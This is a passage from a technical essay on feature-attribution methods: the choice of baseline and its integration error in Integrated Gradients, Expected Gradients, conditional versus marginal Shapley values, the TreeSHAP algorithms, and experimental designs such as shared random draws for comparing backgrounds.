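In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) measured the error for several baselines on real text. Their model, BERTAgent, scores how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). They explained its scores for about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets, using 50 to 1,000 steps.

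Language models represent each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers built four baselines by replacing the embeddings of the text with zeros, with the embedding of the model's mask symbol, with that of its padding symbol, or with the average of all embeddings. They measured the relative error

$$\left|\frac{\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i-\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)}{f(x)-f(x')}\right|$$

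At the same number of steps, the mask baseline had the smallest integration errors, the zero baseline had slightly larger ones, and the padding and average baselines had the largest. Using more than 300 steps reduced the errors only slightly, especially for the mask and zero baselines. Integration error can therefore differ between baselines in real models as well as in toy examples.

Part of the difference may come from the denominator, because the four baselines had different agency scores. When a text and its baseline have similar scores, even a small absolute error produces a large relative error. The ranking therefore doesn't show which baseline leads to the largest errors in the attributions themselves.

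A small integration error doesn't make a baseline a good choice. The mask baseline did worst in Aghababaei and colleagues' deletion tests, which remove the words with the largest attributions and record how the score changes. These tests gave almost identical results for every step count from 50 up, so they can't replace measuring the integration error. The researchers chose the zero baseline with 300 steps.

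For some models even 300 steps are far too few. Cui and Fan explained the outputs of DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. They used a black image as the baseline and calculated attributions for the network's internal features instead of pixels. They started with 256 steps and switched to 2,000 wherever the relative error exceeded 0.5. Over 1,194 photographs, the error for class probabilities, which range from 0 to 1, was still 0.27 with features from an early part of the network. With features from a later part, it was 0.03. Their explanation is that the later features have a less nonlinear relationship with the output.

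Adding steps only where the error is large makes sense when the goal is equal accuracy. An analyst could also drop the predictions that fail the check, but if more fail for one baseline than for the other, the baselines are compared on different predictions. To avoid this, the analyst should drop any prediction that fails for either baseline from both sets of results.

Tuning each method separately creates a similar problem. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested ten explanation methods on computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known. They reported each method's best result across the variants and settings they tried. This is a reasonable way to find out what a method can achieve, but if an analyst picks the best step count separately for each baseline, the difference between the results no longer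 comes from the baselines alone.

### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients extends Integrated Gradients from a single baseline to a background distribution. It draws both the reference $R$ and the position $\alpha$ at random:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{R,\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-R_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(R+\alpha(x-R)\big)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a fixed reference, the average over $\alpha$ is the Integrated Gradients attribution against that reference. The target is therefore the average of these attributions over the background, as with Shapley values.

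In practice, the software averages a finite number of draws, each requiring one gradient. The average is unbiased but varies from run to run, and completeness holds only in the limit as the number of draws grows. In the product model, a single draw with the reference (0, 0) and the position $\alpha=1$ gives attributions of 4 and 4, which sum to twice the correct total.

Suppose the background consists of (0, 0) and (1, 0) in equal shares. The target for $x_1$ is then 1.5, the mean of 2 and 1. With $K$ independent draws, the variance of the estimate is

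$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_1)=\frac{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_\alpha^2}{K}$$

where $\sigma_R^2=0.25$ is the variance of the exact attributions between the two references and $\sigma_\alpha^2=0.83$ is the average variance between positions on a line. The table compares several ways to spend 128 gradients on this model.

| Background | Use of the 128 gradients | Standard error for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
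| (0, 0) only | 128 midpoint steps | 0 |
| (0, 0) only | 128 random positions | 0.10 |
| Both references | 128 random references, one random position each | 0.09 |
| Both references | 8 random references, 16 midpoint steps each | 0.18 |

A typical comparison of Integrated Gradients (first row) with Expected Gradients (third row) changes both the background, from one reference to a distribution, and the estimator, from evenly spaced steps to random draws. The second row uses random positions with a single baseline and is just as noisy as the third, so most of the added noise comes from the estimator. To change only the background, an analyst can apply the same integration rule to every reference and average the results.

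The last row resembles the version of Expected Gradients that *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) used in a benchmark of image explanations. That version averages eight estimates of 16 steps each, using the Gauss–Legendre rule, which is more accurate and spaces the points unevenly. This limits the integration error of each estimate but represents the whole background with only eight references.

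Published comparisons often change the budget as well. On AlexNet, Hesse and colleagues found Expected Gradients worse than Integrated Gradients on all four of their quality scores, but they used one gradient per explanation for Expected Gradients and 128 for Integrated Gradients. The budget mattered in another of their experiments, where they used attributions to guide the training of a model that predicts deaths from health-survey data. The model's accuracy improved as they increased the number of draws with the background unchanged. With about 32 draws, Expected Gradients matched their own method, which uses a zero baseline and a bias-free network, and with more draws it did slightly better.

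Aghababaei and colleagues likewise found that GradientSHAP, which also samples references and positions, did worse than Integrated Gradients in their deletion tests. GradientSHAP took 0.05 seconds per text, while Integrated Gradients took 0.45 seconds at 300 steps. The weaker result may be due to less computation, the references, or both.

### The same settings in two packages

The same method, baseline and number of steps can give different results in different software. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) compares two packages, TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2, which rely on the Captum and Zennit libraries, respectively, for Integrated Gradients. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise right bundle branch block, a disturbance of the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms. They then explained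 its predictions for 443 recordings with both packages, using a baseline of zeros and 50 steps each time.

The two packages did not agree on the overall order of the attributions, with a rank correlation that averaged −0.14 and did not exceed 0.5 for any recording. They partly agreed on where the largest attributions were. The top 5% of points had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.26, which means that the packages shared roughly 40% of them, compared with about 5% for two random selections.

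Peter and colleagues don't explain why the packages give different attributions for Integrated Gradients. The four other methods they compared gave identical explanations across packages once the parameters matched, so it is unlikely that the packages received different data or explained different outputs. The cause is more likely to be in the code for Integrated Gradients itself, for example in where it evaluates the gradients or whether it multiplies them by the distance from the baseline. Ordinary integration error seems too small to be the cause, since it would have to be about as large as the attributions to destroy the ranking. A completeness check in each package would be a good first test, because with the same model, input and baseline, both sets of attributions must have the same sum.

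In one of the researchers' examples, only the Zennit-based explanation highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists use to recognise the condition. This doesn't prove that it was the correct explanation, because the network may rely on something else.

The two packages' explanations differed even though both used the same baseline. If an analyst had used one package with a zero baseline and the other with an average heartbeat as the baseline, the explanations could have differed just as much, and the analyst might have attributed the whole difference to the baseline.

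### Current proposals for the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model output close to zero. Cui and Fan reject the second condition because DETR still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, and finding an input that makes all its outputs zero is practically impossible. They propose choosing the baseline from the inputs alone. Any valid image will do, as long as the analyst presents the result as an explanation of the difference between two outputs. This fits the view that the background is part of the question.

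Their proposal to replace the usual quality tests with the completeness error is less convincing. They hold that a sufficiently small error is good reason to trust the method, but the error measures only how well the sum approximates the integral, and errors in separate features can cancel. It also can't help anyone choose a baseline, because using the input itself as the baseline makes the error exactly zero while giving every feature an attribution of zero.

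Other researchers want to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. Martino and Tschiatschek describe proposals to average over sets of baselines or to weight candidates by their suitability. Their own method, FRInGe, defines the reference as a prediction instead of an input. This prediction gives every class the same probability, which represents having no information. The algorithm changes the image step by step so that the model's prediction moves towards this reference, and adds up the gradients along the way. The final image serves as the baseline.

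This creates a source of error that ordinary Integrated Gradients does not have, because the algorithm may fail to reach the intended reference. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore report both the completeness error relative to the final image and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final prediction and equal probabilities. With 1,000 classes, this divergence is 0 for equal probabilities and 6.9 for complete certainty. In a version without a limit on how far the image can move in one step, the average divergence was 0.15 for the ResNet-18 network but 2.4 for the larger ResNet-50. Adding the limit often reduced the completeness error but tended to leave the final prediction further from the reference, so an integral can be accurate even when its path ends at the wrong background.

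FRInGe took between 5 and 22 times as long per image as 300-step Integrated Gradients. In a comparison with ten other methods, it had the best average on one quality score for five of six networks. But FRInGe differs from Integrated Gradients in its reference, its path and its number of steps, so this result doesn't show that the new reference is better. The researchers also tested FRInGe with parts of the algorithm removed, but always with the same reference.

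## Backgrounds and feature-removal rules that require different algorithms

In the comparisons so far, an analyst could run the same software with two different backgrounds, changing nothing else. This works because each background is a single set of references used for every coalition. Some definitions fill in absent features by a rule that no single set of references can express, so switching to one of them also requires a different algorithm.

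### Conditional Shapley values

The best-known rule of this kind draws the absent features only from members of the population who share the known ones. Its value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

where $X$ is a random member of the population. The resulting attributions are conditional Shapley values. The ones discussed so far, which fill the gaps without regard to the known features, are marginal Shapley values. For the man who lifts well in the hiring example, with the applicant population in both columns, the two differ as follows.

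| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither feature known | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Value with only "male" known | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| Value with only "good lifter" known | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of "male" | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| Attribution of "good lifter" | 0.450 | 0.472 |

Under the conditional rule, fixing "male" removes the women from the pool, and 50 of the remaining 90 applicants lift well. Fixing "good lifter" leaves only men, so the value is already 1.

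The conditional column therefore uses men as references for one coalition and good lifters for another. With $d$ features, each input needs $2^d-2$ such reference distributions, or 65,534 for 16 features. These distributions do not form a single background, and the attribution is no longer an average of attributions against single references, because different coalitions average over different people. The two rules agree only in special cases, such as when the features are independent.

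Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If the company hired every man regardless of lifting ability, "male" and "good lifter" would each receive 0.05 instead of their marginal values of 0.10 and 0, because knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a similar example and calls such conditional values misleading. They mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but the credit to lifting is correct for someone who wants to know what each fact about an applicant reveals about the likely decision.

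In software, "interventional" usually refers to marginal values, but Watson uses it for a causal rule, which gives the absent features the distribution they would have if someone set the known features to their current values. The causal rule differs from the marginal rule when a known feature influences an absent one, and applying it requires knowledge of cause and effect.

### Estimating the conditional distributions

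In the hiring example, we can find the conditional shares by counting applicants. Real datasets soon run out of exact matches, especially if features are continuous, so we have to model the conditional distributions. *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of doing this into six classes.

| Class | How it estimates the value of a coalition | Main risk |
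|---|---|---|
| Independence | Draws absent features from all training rows | Gives marginal values instead |
| Empirical | Draws them from rows that resemble the input on the known features | Too few similar rows |
| Parametric | Fits a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, and draws from it | The data follow another distribution |
| Generative | Trains a flexible model to generate the absent features | The model fits poorly |
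| Separate regression | Trains one regression per coalition to predict the model's output from the known features | The regression is too simple |
| Surrogate regression | Trains a single regression for all coalitions | One regression has to learn every pattern of absence |

The regression methods can estimate the conditional expectation of $f(X)$ given the known features without random draws, because it is the function of those features that predicts $f(X)$ with the smallest mean squared error.

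An implementation setting can change which definition the result matches. The empirical method's bandwidth determines how similar a row must be to count. If the bandwidth is so wide that all rows count equally, the method returns marginal values.

Olsen and colleagues tested the classes on simulated data with eight Gaussian features. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 and weakened with distance. In the main experiments they trained each model on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions. Because they had chosen the distribution, they could draw from the true conditional distributions and calculate the target attributions as precisely as they wished. They also evaluated every coalition, so the errors came only from estimating the coalition values.

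The independence method was among the most accurate when features were uncorrelated, but often the worst when they were strongly correlated. Parametric methods that assumed the right distribution were the most accurate in most settings, but the Gaussian method lost this advantage on skewed data with heavy tails. When the distribution was unknown, generative methods did best at low to moderate correlation, and separate regressions caught up as the correlation grew.

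Regressions also tended to do better when they resembled the model being explained, for example when both used trees. An estimator chosen for its accuracy on one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, even with the same data and definition.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The Gaussian method needed 250 draws for each coalition and prediction, almost 16 million model evaluations in all. In one experiment this took 37 minutes of processor time, while one of the separate regressions, once trained, explained all 250 predictions in half a second.

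On real data nobody knows the true conditional values, so Olsen and colleagues used an indirect score. It is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the estimated coalition value $\hat v$, averaged over coalitions and test inputs. Its expected value splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\hat v(S,x))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(v(S,x)-\hat v(S,x))^2\big]+c$$

The constant $c$ measures how much predictions vary among inputs with the same known features. It is the same for every method, so a lower score means more accurate coalition values. But $c$ is unknown, and errors in coalition values can cancel when the Shapley formula combines them. In the simulations, methods with lower scores generally had more accurate attributions too.

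*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) repeated the real-data comparison with the same datasets, splits and explained models, and added TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN can make predictions for a new table without further training, which makes it practical to use a separate, powerful regression for each coalition.

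| Dataset | Independence | Best earlier method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

TabPFN had the best score on the first three, where the explained models are smooth. For Abalone with all features, it took about four minutes on a graphics card, while the best earlier method took almost 12 hours on an ordinary processor. Tree-based regressions did better on Wine and Adult, where the explained models are built from trees. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse on these two datasets. That description is fair for Adult, but on Wine TabPFN's score is closer to the independence method's score than to the best one.

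### Two TreeSHAP algorithms

For models made of decision trees, the SHAP software offers two algorithms whose names suggest that they differ only in where the background comes from. Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal Shapley values for the background rows it receives. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background rows, because it uses counts stored in the tree, which record how many training rows went each way at every split. It finds the value of a coalition as follows:

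1. Start at the top of the tree.
2. If a split uses a known feature, follow the branch that the input takes.
3. If it uses an absent feature, follow both branches and weight each by its share of the training rows that reached the split.
4. Add up the weighted values of the leaves.

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have both a high income and a good credit score. In the training data, 40% of applicants have both, 10% have only a high income, 10% have only a good score, and 40% have neither. One tree checks income first and another checks the credit score first, but they make the same decision for everybody. For an applicant who has both, the calculations are:

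| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent, income first | Path-dependent, credit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither known | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Value with only income known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value with only credit known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of income | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Attribution of credit score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

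Interventional TreeSHAP gives each feature 0.30 for either tree. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives one feature three times as much as the other, and the order of the splits determines which. It mixes the conditional and marginal rules, because the counts at the lower split cover only the rows that passed the upper one, while the counts at the top cover all rows. In the first tree, the lower counts give the conditional share of high earners who have a good score, 80%, and the top counts give the marginal share of high earners, 50%.

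The two features are equally good first splits in this example, so the ranking could depend on which column comes first in the data. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) construct a similar pair of trees that compute the same function but get different rankings for a sizeable share of inputs. They also show that the path-dependent values generally estimate neither the marginal nor the conditional values, but match the marginal values if the features are independent in the training data.

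Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that more data does not remove the discrepancy. They also measured it on 96 benchmark datasets by splitting each model's predictions into the effects of single features and of interactions, then comparing the importance of the leading effects with values based on the full training data. An older algorithm that relies on the same stored counts produced differences of more than 30% on 33 datasets. Marginal calculations with 100 random background rows produced differences that large on only nine. For these models, changing the removal rule often mattered more than using a small background sample.

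The main advantage of the stored counts is speed, but faster algorithms for marginal values have reduced it. Liu and colleagues' FastPD processes the background rows once and reuses the results for every prediction. With 8,000 background rows and 8,000 predictions, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 295 seconds for interventional TreeSHAP. For moderately deep trees, it is therefore often practical to use the whole training set under the marginal rule.

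### Which definitions allow exact computation

Some differences between algorithms are unavoidable because one definition is much harder to compute than another. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) determines which combinations of model and definition can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It calls a combination intractable if it is NP-hard or similarly difficult. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

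For single decision trees and for tree ensembles that add up numerical outputs, marginal values against a finite dataset can be computed in polynomial time, as can values against a single baseline. Computing conditional values for the same models and data is NP-hard. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional definitions are equivalent, so this difference in difficulty disappears.

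For other models, computing attributions is hard even with a single baseline. Marzouk and colleagues prove this for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, using the puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all $m$ conditions. For each condition, they build a tree that votes 1 only if the condition holds and an extra feature is switched on. They add $m-1$ trees that always vote 0, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all the conditions hold. The input has every feature switched on and the baseline has every feature switched off, so the coalitions cover every choice of values. The extra feature then has a positive attribution exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact algorithm for the attribution would also solve the puzzle. They obtain similar results for several kinds of neural network.

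These results concern how the worst case grows with problem size and do not rule out exact answers for particular models. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) therefore also considers whether a problem becomes manageable when one of its parameters is small. For example, the computation FastPD requires can grow exponentially with tree depth but only linearly with the number of rows.

Because of the asymmetry, the marginal attributions for a large decision tree may be exact while the conditional ones contain modelling error. Chen and colleagues also found in 2022 that no algorithm designed specifically for deep networks estimated conditional values.

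### Whether definition and algorithm are inseparable

A sceptic could argue that definition and implementation cannot be separated here, because nobody observes the conditional distributions in real data and each estimator supplies its own version of them. "Conditional Shapley values with a Gaussian model" and "conditional Shapley values with TabPFN" would then be two different methods, with no common target to check them against.

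But small problems show that the target exists independently of any estimator. The conditional attributions in the hiring example, 0.028 and 0.472, follow from the population alone. In the simulations by Olsen and colleagues, the targets came from known distributions, and the estimators approximated them with varying accuracy.

Different algorithms can also compute the same quantity. Alibi's software tutorial *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* applies KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP to the same income model with the same 200 background rows. KernelSHAP's attributions approached TreeSHAP's as it sampled more feature subsets, and the two algorithms ranked the features identically by overall importance across 500 predictions.

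The sceptic's argument fits path-dependent TreeSHAP better, because that method's result depends on the tree's internal structure. But Filom and colleagues can still state its value function exactly. As with a k-means background, the difference from the marginal values is an error only if the analyst wanted marginal values.

For larger problems, the analyst has to measure the modelling error and report it with the comparison. The real-data scores already provide some limits, because the constant $c$ must lie between zero and the best method's expected score. Since $c$ cannot be negative, the best estimator's root-mean-square error is at most the square root of its own score. Apart from a little sampling noise, the independence method returns marginal coalition values, so its score minus $c$ is the mean squared gap between the two definitions. The root-mean-square gap is therefore at least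 the square root of the difference between the independence score and the best score.

| Dataset | Gap between marginal and conditional values, at least | Error of the best estimator, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 2.75 | 1.07 |
| Diabetes | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Wine | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Adult | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Modelling error cannot explain the gap for Abalone, where the model predicts the age of shellfish. The features are measurements of size and weight with an average correlation of 0.89, so the marginal rule often evaluates the model on animals that could hardly exist. The definitions also differ on the other three datasets, by at least 0.12 in predicted probability for Adult, but the estimates could be off by about as much as the gap. The upper limits on this error are probably far too pessimistic, since they assume that the known features always determine the prediction.

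These limits apply to averages over coalitions and inputs, so a claim about one feature in one explanation needs a more direct check. An analyst can estimate the conditional attribution with several methods from different classes. If they all give income a negative attribution while the exact marginal attribution is clearly positive, the difference probably comes from the definitions. If the conditional estimates have different signs, the comparison cannot show whether the definitions or the estimation caused the difference for that feature. Agreement among the estimates is not conclusive, because all the methods are fitted to the same rows and may share an error. A simulation with similar data and known distributions, like those of Olsen and colleagues, can show how large such errors tend to be.

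Comparing marginal with conditional values for the same population shows the effect of the removal rule. To find the effect of the population under the conditional rule, the analyst has to estimate a new set of distributions for each group, and the estimation errors may differ between groups. Suppose a lender in the income and credit example accepts everyone with a high income, a good credit score, or both. The correlation between high income and a good score is 0.6 among all applicants but −0.2 among accepted applicants, because anyone accepted without one must have the other. The accepted group also has fewer rows to learn from. An estimator that works well for all applicants may therefore work badly for the accepted ones, so the analyst needs a separate error estimate for each group.

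## Experimental designs that isolate the effect of the background

The difference between two reported attributions is the effect of the background (the difference between their targets) plus systematic and random errors. An experiment can isolate the effect by removing the errors, making them negligible, making them cancel, or measuring and subtracting them. The table lists a design for each approach, from strongest to weakest.

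| Design | What it does to random error | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Removes it | Nothing, for the given background rows |
| One estimator run until its error is small | Shrinks it | The estimator's bias |
| Shared draws | Cancels part of it | Bias and the uncancelled part |
| Repeated runs crossed with backgrounds | Measures it | Bias and uncertainty in the measurement |

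All four designs keep the model, the explained inputs and the software settings the same for every background. An analyst can combine the designs, for instance by repeating a comparison that uses shared draws.

### Exact enumeration and long runs

Exact enumeration, which settled the question in the hiring example, is feasible more often than the exponential number of coalitions suggests. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) explained a model with 12 features using 40 background rows and 1,500 coalitions per explanation, or 60,000 model evaluations. Using all 4,096 coalitions would have taken 163,840 evaluations, less than three times as many, and given exact attributions for that 40-row background.

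When there are too many features to enumerate, the next best design is to run the same estimator with both backgrounds to equal accuracy, continuing until the error is small compared with the smallest difference that matters. If the runs are independent, the relevant error is the standard error of the difference, $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$.

The analyst should check that the error shrinks as expected, and check for bias separately. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, which introduced DAG-SHAP, includes a test with 100 features in which two independent runs differed by 5.17% on average with 128 feature orders, 4.23% with 256 and 3.71% with 384. By the square-root rule, the last two figures should have been about 3.7% and 3.0%. When errors shrink this slowly, there may be another source of randomness that extra orders do not reduce, and the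 analyst should look for it before using more orders.

### Shared draws

Researchers who compare simulated systems, such as two designs for a queue, often feed both the same random numbers, a technique called common random numbers. In comparisons of explanations, this means using the same random coalitions or feature orders for every background.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the reported attributions of one feature under two backgrounds, with averages $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ over endless reruns. Expanding the square gives

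$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((A-\bar A)-(B-\bar B)\big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Glasserman and Yao (1992) explain in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* that the variance of the difference between two systems' outputs depends on the variance of each output, which the systems determine, and on the covariance between them, which the experimenter controls. Independent draws make the covariance zero. Shared draws reduce the variance of the difference if they make the covariance positive.

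The product model $f=x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 2) shows both a success and a failure. Suppose we estimate the attribution of $x_1$ by averaging its credit over $n$ random feature orders, without adding the reverse of each order (plain permutation sampling).

| Baseline | Credit if $x_1$ joins first | Credit if $x_1$ joins second | Target | Variance of one credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
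| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If we compare the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) using independent orders, the variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the two variances, $5/n$. With shared orders, the difference between the two credits is 0 or 2 in each order, so the variance is only $1/n$. We get the same result from the covariance of the credits, which is 2, since $4+1-2\times2=1$. Estimating the true difference, which is 1, with a standard error of 0.05 takes 2,000 orders per baseline with independent draws and 400 with shared ones.

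Comparing (0, 0) with (0, 4) using independent orders gives a variance of $8/n$. With shared orders, the difference is 8 if $x_1$ joins first and 0 if it joins second, so the variance is $16/n$. Sharing doubles the variance because the covariance is −4.

The sign of the interaction between the features explains the contrast. Against a baseline $(r_1,r_2)$, the interaction is $I=(2-r_1)(2-r_2)$, and the credit of $x_1$ lies $I/2$ above or below its target depending on whether it joins second or first. The variances of the difference are therefore

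$$\text{independent: }\frac{I_A^2+I_B^2}{4n},\qquad \text{shared: }\frac{(I_A-I_B)^2}{4n}$$

Sharing helps exactly when the two interactions have the same sign. They are 4 and 2 for the first pair of baselines and 4 and −4 for the second, so sharing helps only for the first pair.

This agrees with Glasserman and Yao's general condition. The covariance cannot be negative if neither output falls when a shared random input rises. Here the random input is the position of $x_1$ in the order. Joining later raises its credit against (0, 0) and (1, 0) but lowers it against (0, 4). Glasserman and Yao also stress continuity, meaning that similar systems should give similar outputs for the same random numbers. For any given order, two nearly identical backgrounds produce nearly the same credit, so sharing orders cancels most of the noise when the difference between targets is hardest to detect.

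An analyst can check whether sharing orders helped without evaluating the model again. A run with shared orders supplies a credit against each background for every order, so the analyst can compare the variance of the differences with the sum of the two separate variances. If the variance of the differences is larger, independent orders would have been better. The result may differ between features and between predictions.

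### Combining shared draws with other methods

The benefit can also disappear when the estimator changes. *Glass-Box Analysis for Computer Systems* (2025) uses the term antithetic pair for a feature order and its reverse. If $X$ and $Y$ are the credits in the two orders, their mean has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X+Y}{2}\Big)=\frac14\big(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\big)$$

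Negative covariance helps here because the two credits are averaged, not subtracted. For the product of two features, it removes the sampling error entirely, so shared draws have no error left to cancel.

With three features, combining the two techniques can backfire. Take $f=x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (2, 2, 2), with the baselines (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 4). The targets for $x_1$ are 3.33 and 5.33. The table gives the variance of the estimated difference when each baseline gets $n$ orders in total.

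| | Independent between baselines | Shared between baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | $48.4/n$ | $20/n$ |
| Forward and reverse pairs | $8.9/n$ | $16/n$ |

With single orders, most of the noise comes from the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which has the same sign against both baselines. Pairing removes that noise and leaves the noise from the three-way interaction, which has opposite signs against the two baselines. An analyst who tested shared draws with single orders and then switched to SHAP's PermutationExplainer, which uses pairs, would have to repeat the test.

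The references can share draws too if the populations overlap. Suppose a lender accepts a share $p$ of its applicants. The attribution against all applicants is the average of the attributions against accepted and rejected ones, weighted by their shares, so

$$\phi^{\text{accepted}}-\phi^{\text{all}}=(1-p)\big(\phi^{\text{accepted}}-\phi^{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

An analyst can therefore sample accepted and rejected applicants separately and multiply the difference by $1-p$. This multiplies the variance of the difference by $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.04 if the lender accepts 80% of applicants but 0.72 if it accepts 15%, as in the Lending Club example. Accepted applicants belong to both populations, and this design avoids the noise from sampling them separately for each.

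Setting the same random seed in software may not produce shared draws. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, the coalition seed had no effect. Even a working seed fails to produce shared draws if only one run uses random numbers for an extra step. A simple test is to explain the same prediction twice with the same background and seed. The results must be identical. Generating a list of orders once and passing it to both calculations is safer.

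Because shared draws make the results correlated, an analyst comparing two backgrounds should calculate the standard error from the paired differences. For more than two backgrounds, *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* proposes a regression model whose covariance matrix accounts for the correlations among all the results.

### A noise floor needs the same kind of draws

Patel's experiment shows how easily shared and independent draws get mixed up. Patel tested how explanations change when a data-processing step replaces people's exact ages with a few representative values. Patel trained a random forest to predict high incomes from the Adult census data. Then, without changing the model, Patel sorted ages into three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with about equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bins, for example, the model receives an age of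 29.2 for everyone younger than about 41. Patel then explained predictions for 120 people with KernelSHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered versions of an input.

For each person, Patel used the same seed to compute the explanations before and after binning, then compared them. As a baseline, Patel reran the unchanged condition with different seeds and called the typical change in the explanations the seed-noise floor. The table gives the median change in the attribution for age.

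| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal-width bins | 0.0215 | 0.0073 |
| Ten equal-width bins | 0.0012 | 0.0001 |
| Seed-noise floor | 0.00036 | 0.00226 |

KernelSHAP's change was 2.4 to 59 times its floor across all six binning conditions. LIME's change with ten equal-width bins was only 6% of its floor, but Patel rightly rejects this as evidence that binning had no effect. The floor comes from comparing two independent runs, so its variance is $2\sigma^2$ if each run has variance $\sigma^2$. The comparison before and after binning uses the same draws for both conditions, so its noise has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ if both conditions are equally noisy and have correlation $\rho$. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of this noise is a tenth of the floor's, so an effect well below the floor can still be real.

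The floor can also understate the noise in the shared comparison. For the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 4) in the product example, the floor would have a variance of $8/n$ and the shared comparison one of $16/n$, so noise alone could often exceed the floor. The analyst can measure this noise better by repeating the whole shared comparison with new seeds and calculating the spread of the difference. For KernelSHAP with three equal-width bins, the median change, as a share of the total attribution, was 0.0517, 0.0516 and 0.0516 with three different seeds.

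The large change for KernelSHAP is not a pure effect of the background, however. Let $q$ be the step that replaces an age with its representative value, and let $B$ be the background rows. Patel proves that

$$\mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\mathrm{KernelSHAP}\big(f,\;q(x),\;q(B)\big)$$

for any fixed set of coalitions. KernelSHAP fills each feature either from the input or from a background row, so it makes no difference whether binning comes before or after this step. Binning therefore changes both the explained person and the background. To separate the two, an analyst could add a condition that explains the original person against the binned background. The step from the original condition to this one changes only the background, and the step from there to Patel's condition changes only the person.

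### Repeated runs crossed with backgrounds

An analyst who can neither enumerate the coalitions nor do a long run can still measure the random error by repeating each explanation. A crossed design pairs every background sample with every set of coalitions or feature orders. For example, five samples of rows and five sets of orders give 25 runs per background.

Crossing matters because the sources of error interact. The hiring model illustrates this when the background is the applicant population and 100 random references all share the same ten orders. The values in the table come from applying the variance formula for shared orders to the attribution of "male".

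| What changes between runs | Variance (millionths) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the orders | 272.5 | 0.0165 |
| Only the references | 247.5 | 0.0157 |
| Both | 497.5 | 0.0223 |

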